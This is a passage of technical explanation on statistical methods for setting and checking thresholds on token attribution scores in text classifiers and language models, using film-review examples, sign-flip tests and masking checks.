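With an α of 0.15, at least seven words must pass the cut-off, since 1/6 is greater than 0.15. A short review rarely contains seven influential words, so the method needs to combine many texts. Words that genuinely lower the output, such as "dull", also add to the negative count and make the cut-off stricter. A two-sided version avoids this by using a second replacement and squared differences, but it does not show the direction of the effect.

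Burns and colleagues applied the two-sided version to BERT on 1,000 film reviews, using another copy of BERT to suggest the replacements. This version selected about 4% of the 95,518 words, or roughly four per review. Many of the selected words expressed strong opinions, such as "terrible" and "disappointed", but the list for one review also included "You" and "though".

The method's guarantee is weak for text because it requires the differences to be independent, and those of neighbouring words usually aren't. A looser guarantee, which assumes independent texts, multiplies α by the number of words in the longest text, so the bound exceeds 100% for reviews this long. In simulations with a target of 20%, the actual rate ranged from 0.6% to 21.2%, and the test found between 0.4% and 96% of the important features.

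Applying the formula directly to Integrated Gradients scores would have no such justification, because nothing ensures that unimportant tokens are equally likely to have positive and negative scores. The formula would fail with gradient norms because they are never negative. With no negative values to count, the estimate of false discoveries would stay at its minimum, and almost every token in a large dataset would pass.

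A different test checks whether a word's effect has a consistent direction across texts. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts the grammatical gender of nouns in Occitan, a Romance language. For each part of speech, such as adjectives, the researchers masked all the words in that class and recorded the change in the model's confidence. They then randomly flipped the signs of these changes 10,000 times to see how often random signs would give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one.

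The same test can apply to signed attributions. Suppose "dull" has a negative score in all eight reviews that contain it. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to the eight scores, only two, all negative and all positive, give a mean that far from zero, so the p-value is 2/256, or about 0.8%. Gradient norms would give the same p-value for any word that occurs eight times, even "the", because norms are always positive. The test can miss influential words such as "not", whose effect changes direction from text to text. A developer who tests thousands of words must correct for the number of tests.

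Models that generate text need a different test, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a token with similar tokens and generate several answers to each version of the prompt. They check whether the answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from each other. This gives each token an effect size and a p-value without access to gradients. They average the p-values over several replacements, but an average of p-values is not generally a valid p-value, so the average works better for ranking tokens than for controlling the error rate.

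A typical classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so if replacing a word changes the output even slightly, the replacement caused the change. It is therefore more useful to judge the size of the effect relative to the effects of replacing other words.

### Checking a threshold

One way to check a threshold is to mask the selected tokens, mask a random set of tokens, and compare how much the output changes in each case. Sun matched the size of the random set to the average size of the actual selection, because masking more tokens usually changes the output more, whichever tokens they are.

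The sign matters here as well. For the linear classifier and the thirteen-token review, masking gives these results:

| Tokens masked | Logit afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| superb, moving | −0.70 | 2.70 |
| dull | 3.40 | −1.40 |
| superb, dull | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| superb, dull, moving | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Three random tokens, on average | 1.54 | 0.46 |

Of the 286 ways to choose three of the thirteen tokens, 57 (20%) lower the logit at least as much as "superb", "dull" and "moving" when masked. By this measure, the three strongest tokens look unremarkable, because masking "dull" cancels part of the effect of masking the other two. Masking the positive and negative tokens separately shows both effects. Gradient norms don't show which tokens are positive and which are negative, so a user has to mask the tokens one at a time to find out.

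Another check is to score the same texts with a copy of the classifier whose weights are random. If the threshold selects mostly the same tokens for both models, the selection probably reflects the tokens' position, their frequency or the attribution method rather than anything the classifier learned. Comparing the number of selected tokens may not help much, since a top-3 rule selects three tokens from any model. With a fixed threshold value, the user also needs to account for the different scale of the random model's scores.

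Masking can also help set the threshold. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* started with a cut-off of 80% of the total attribution strength, then tried others. For each cut-off, the researchers added the segments of a reasoning chain one at a time and measured how much each raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. They chose 70% because it gave the clearest separation between selected and unselected segments. This cut-off kept about 33% of the segments, which contained 45% of the tokens. A user of a text classifier could compare cut-offs similarly by masking the tokens on either side of each one.

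Choosing the threshold with the best result makes that result look better than it is. Burns and colleagues call this the "winner's curse", in which features selected for their large measured effects tend to have smaller true effects. A developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of texts and repeating the masking test on another.
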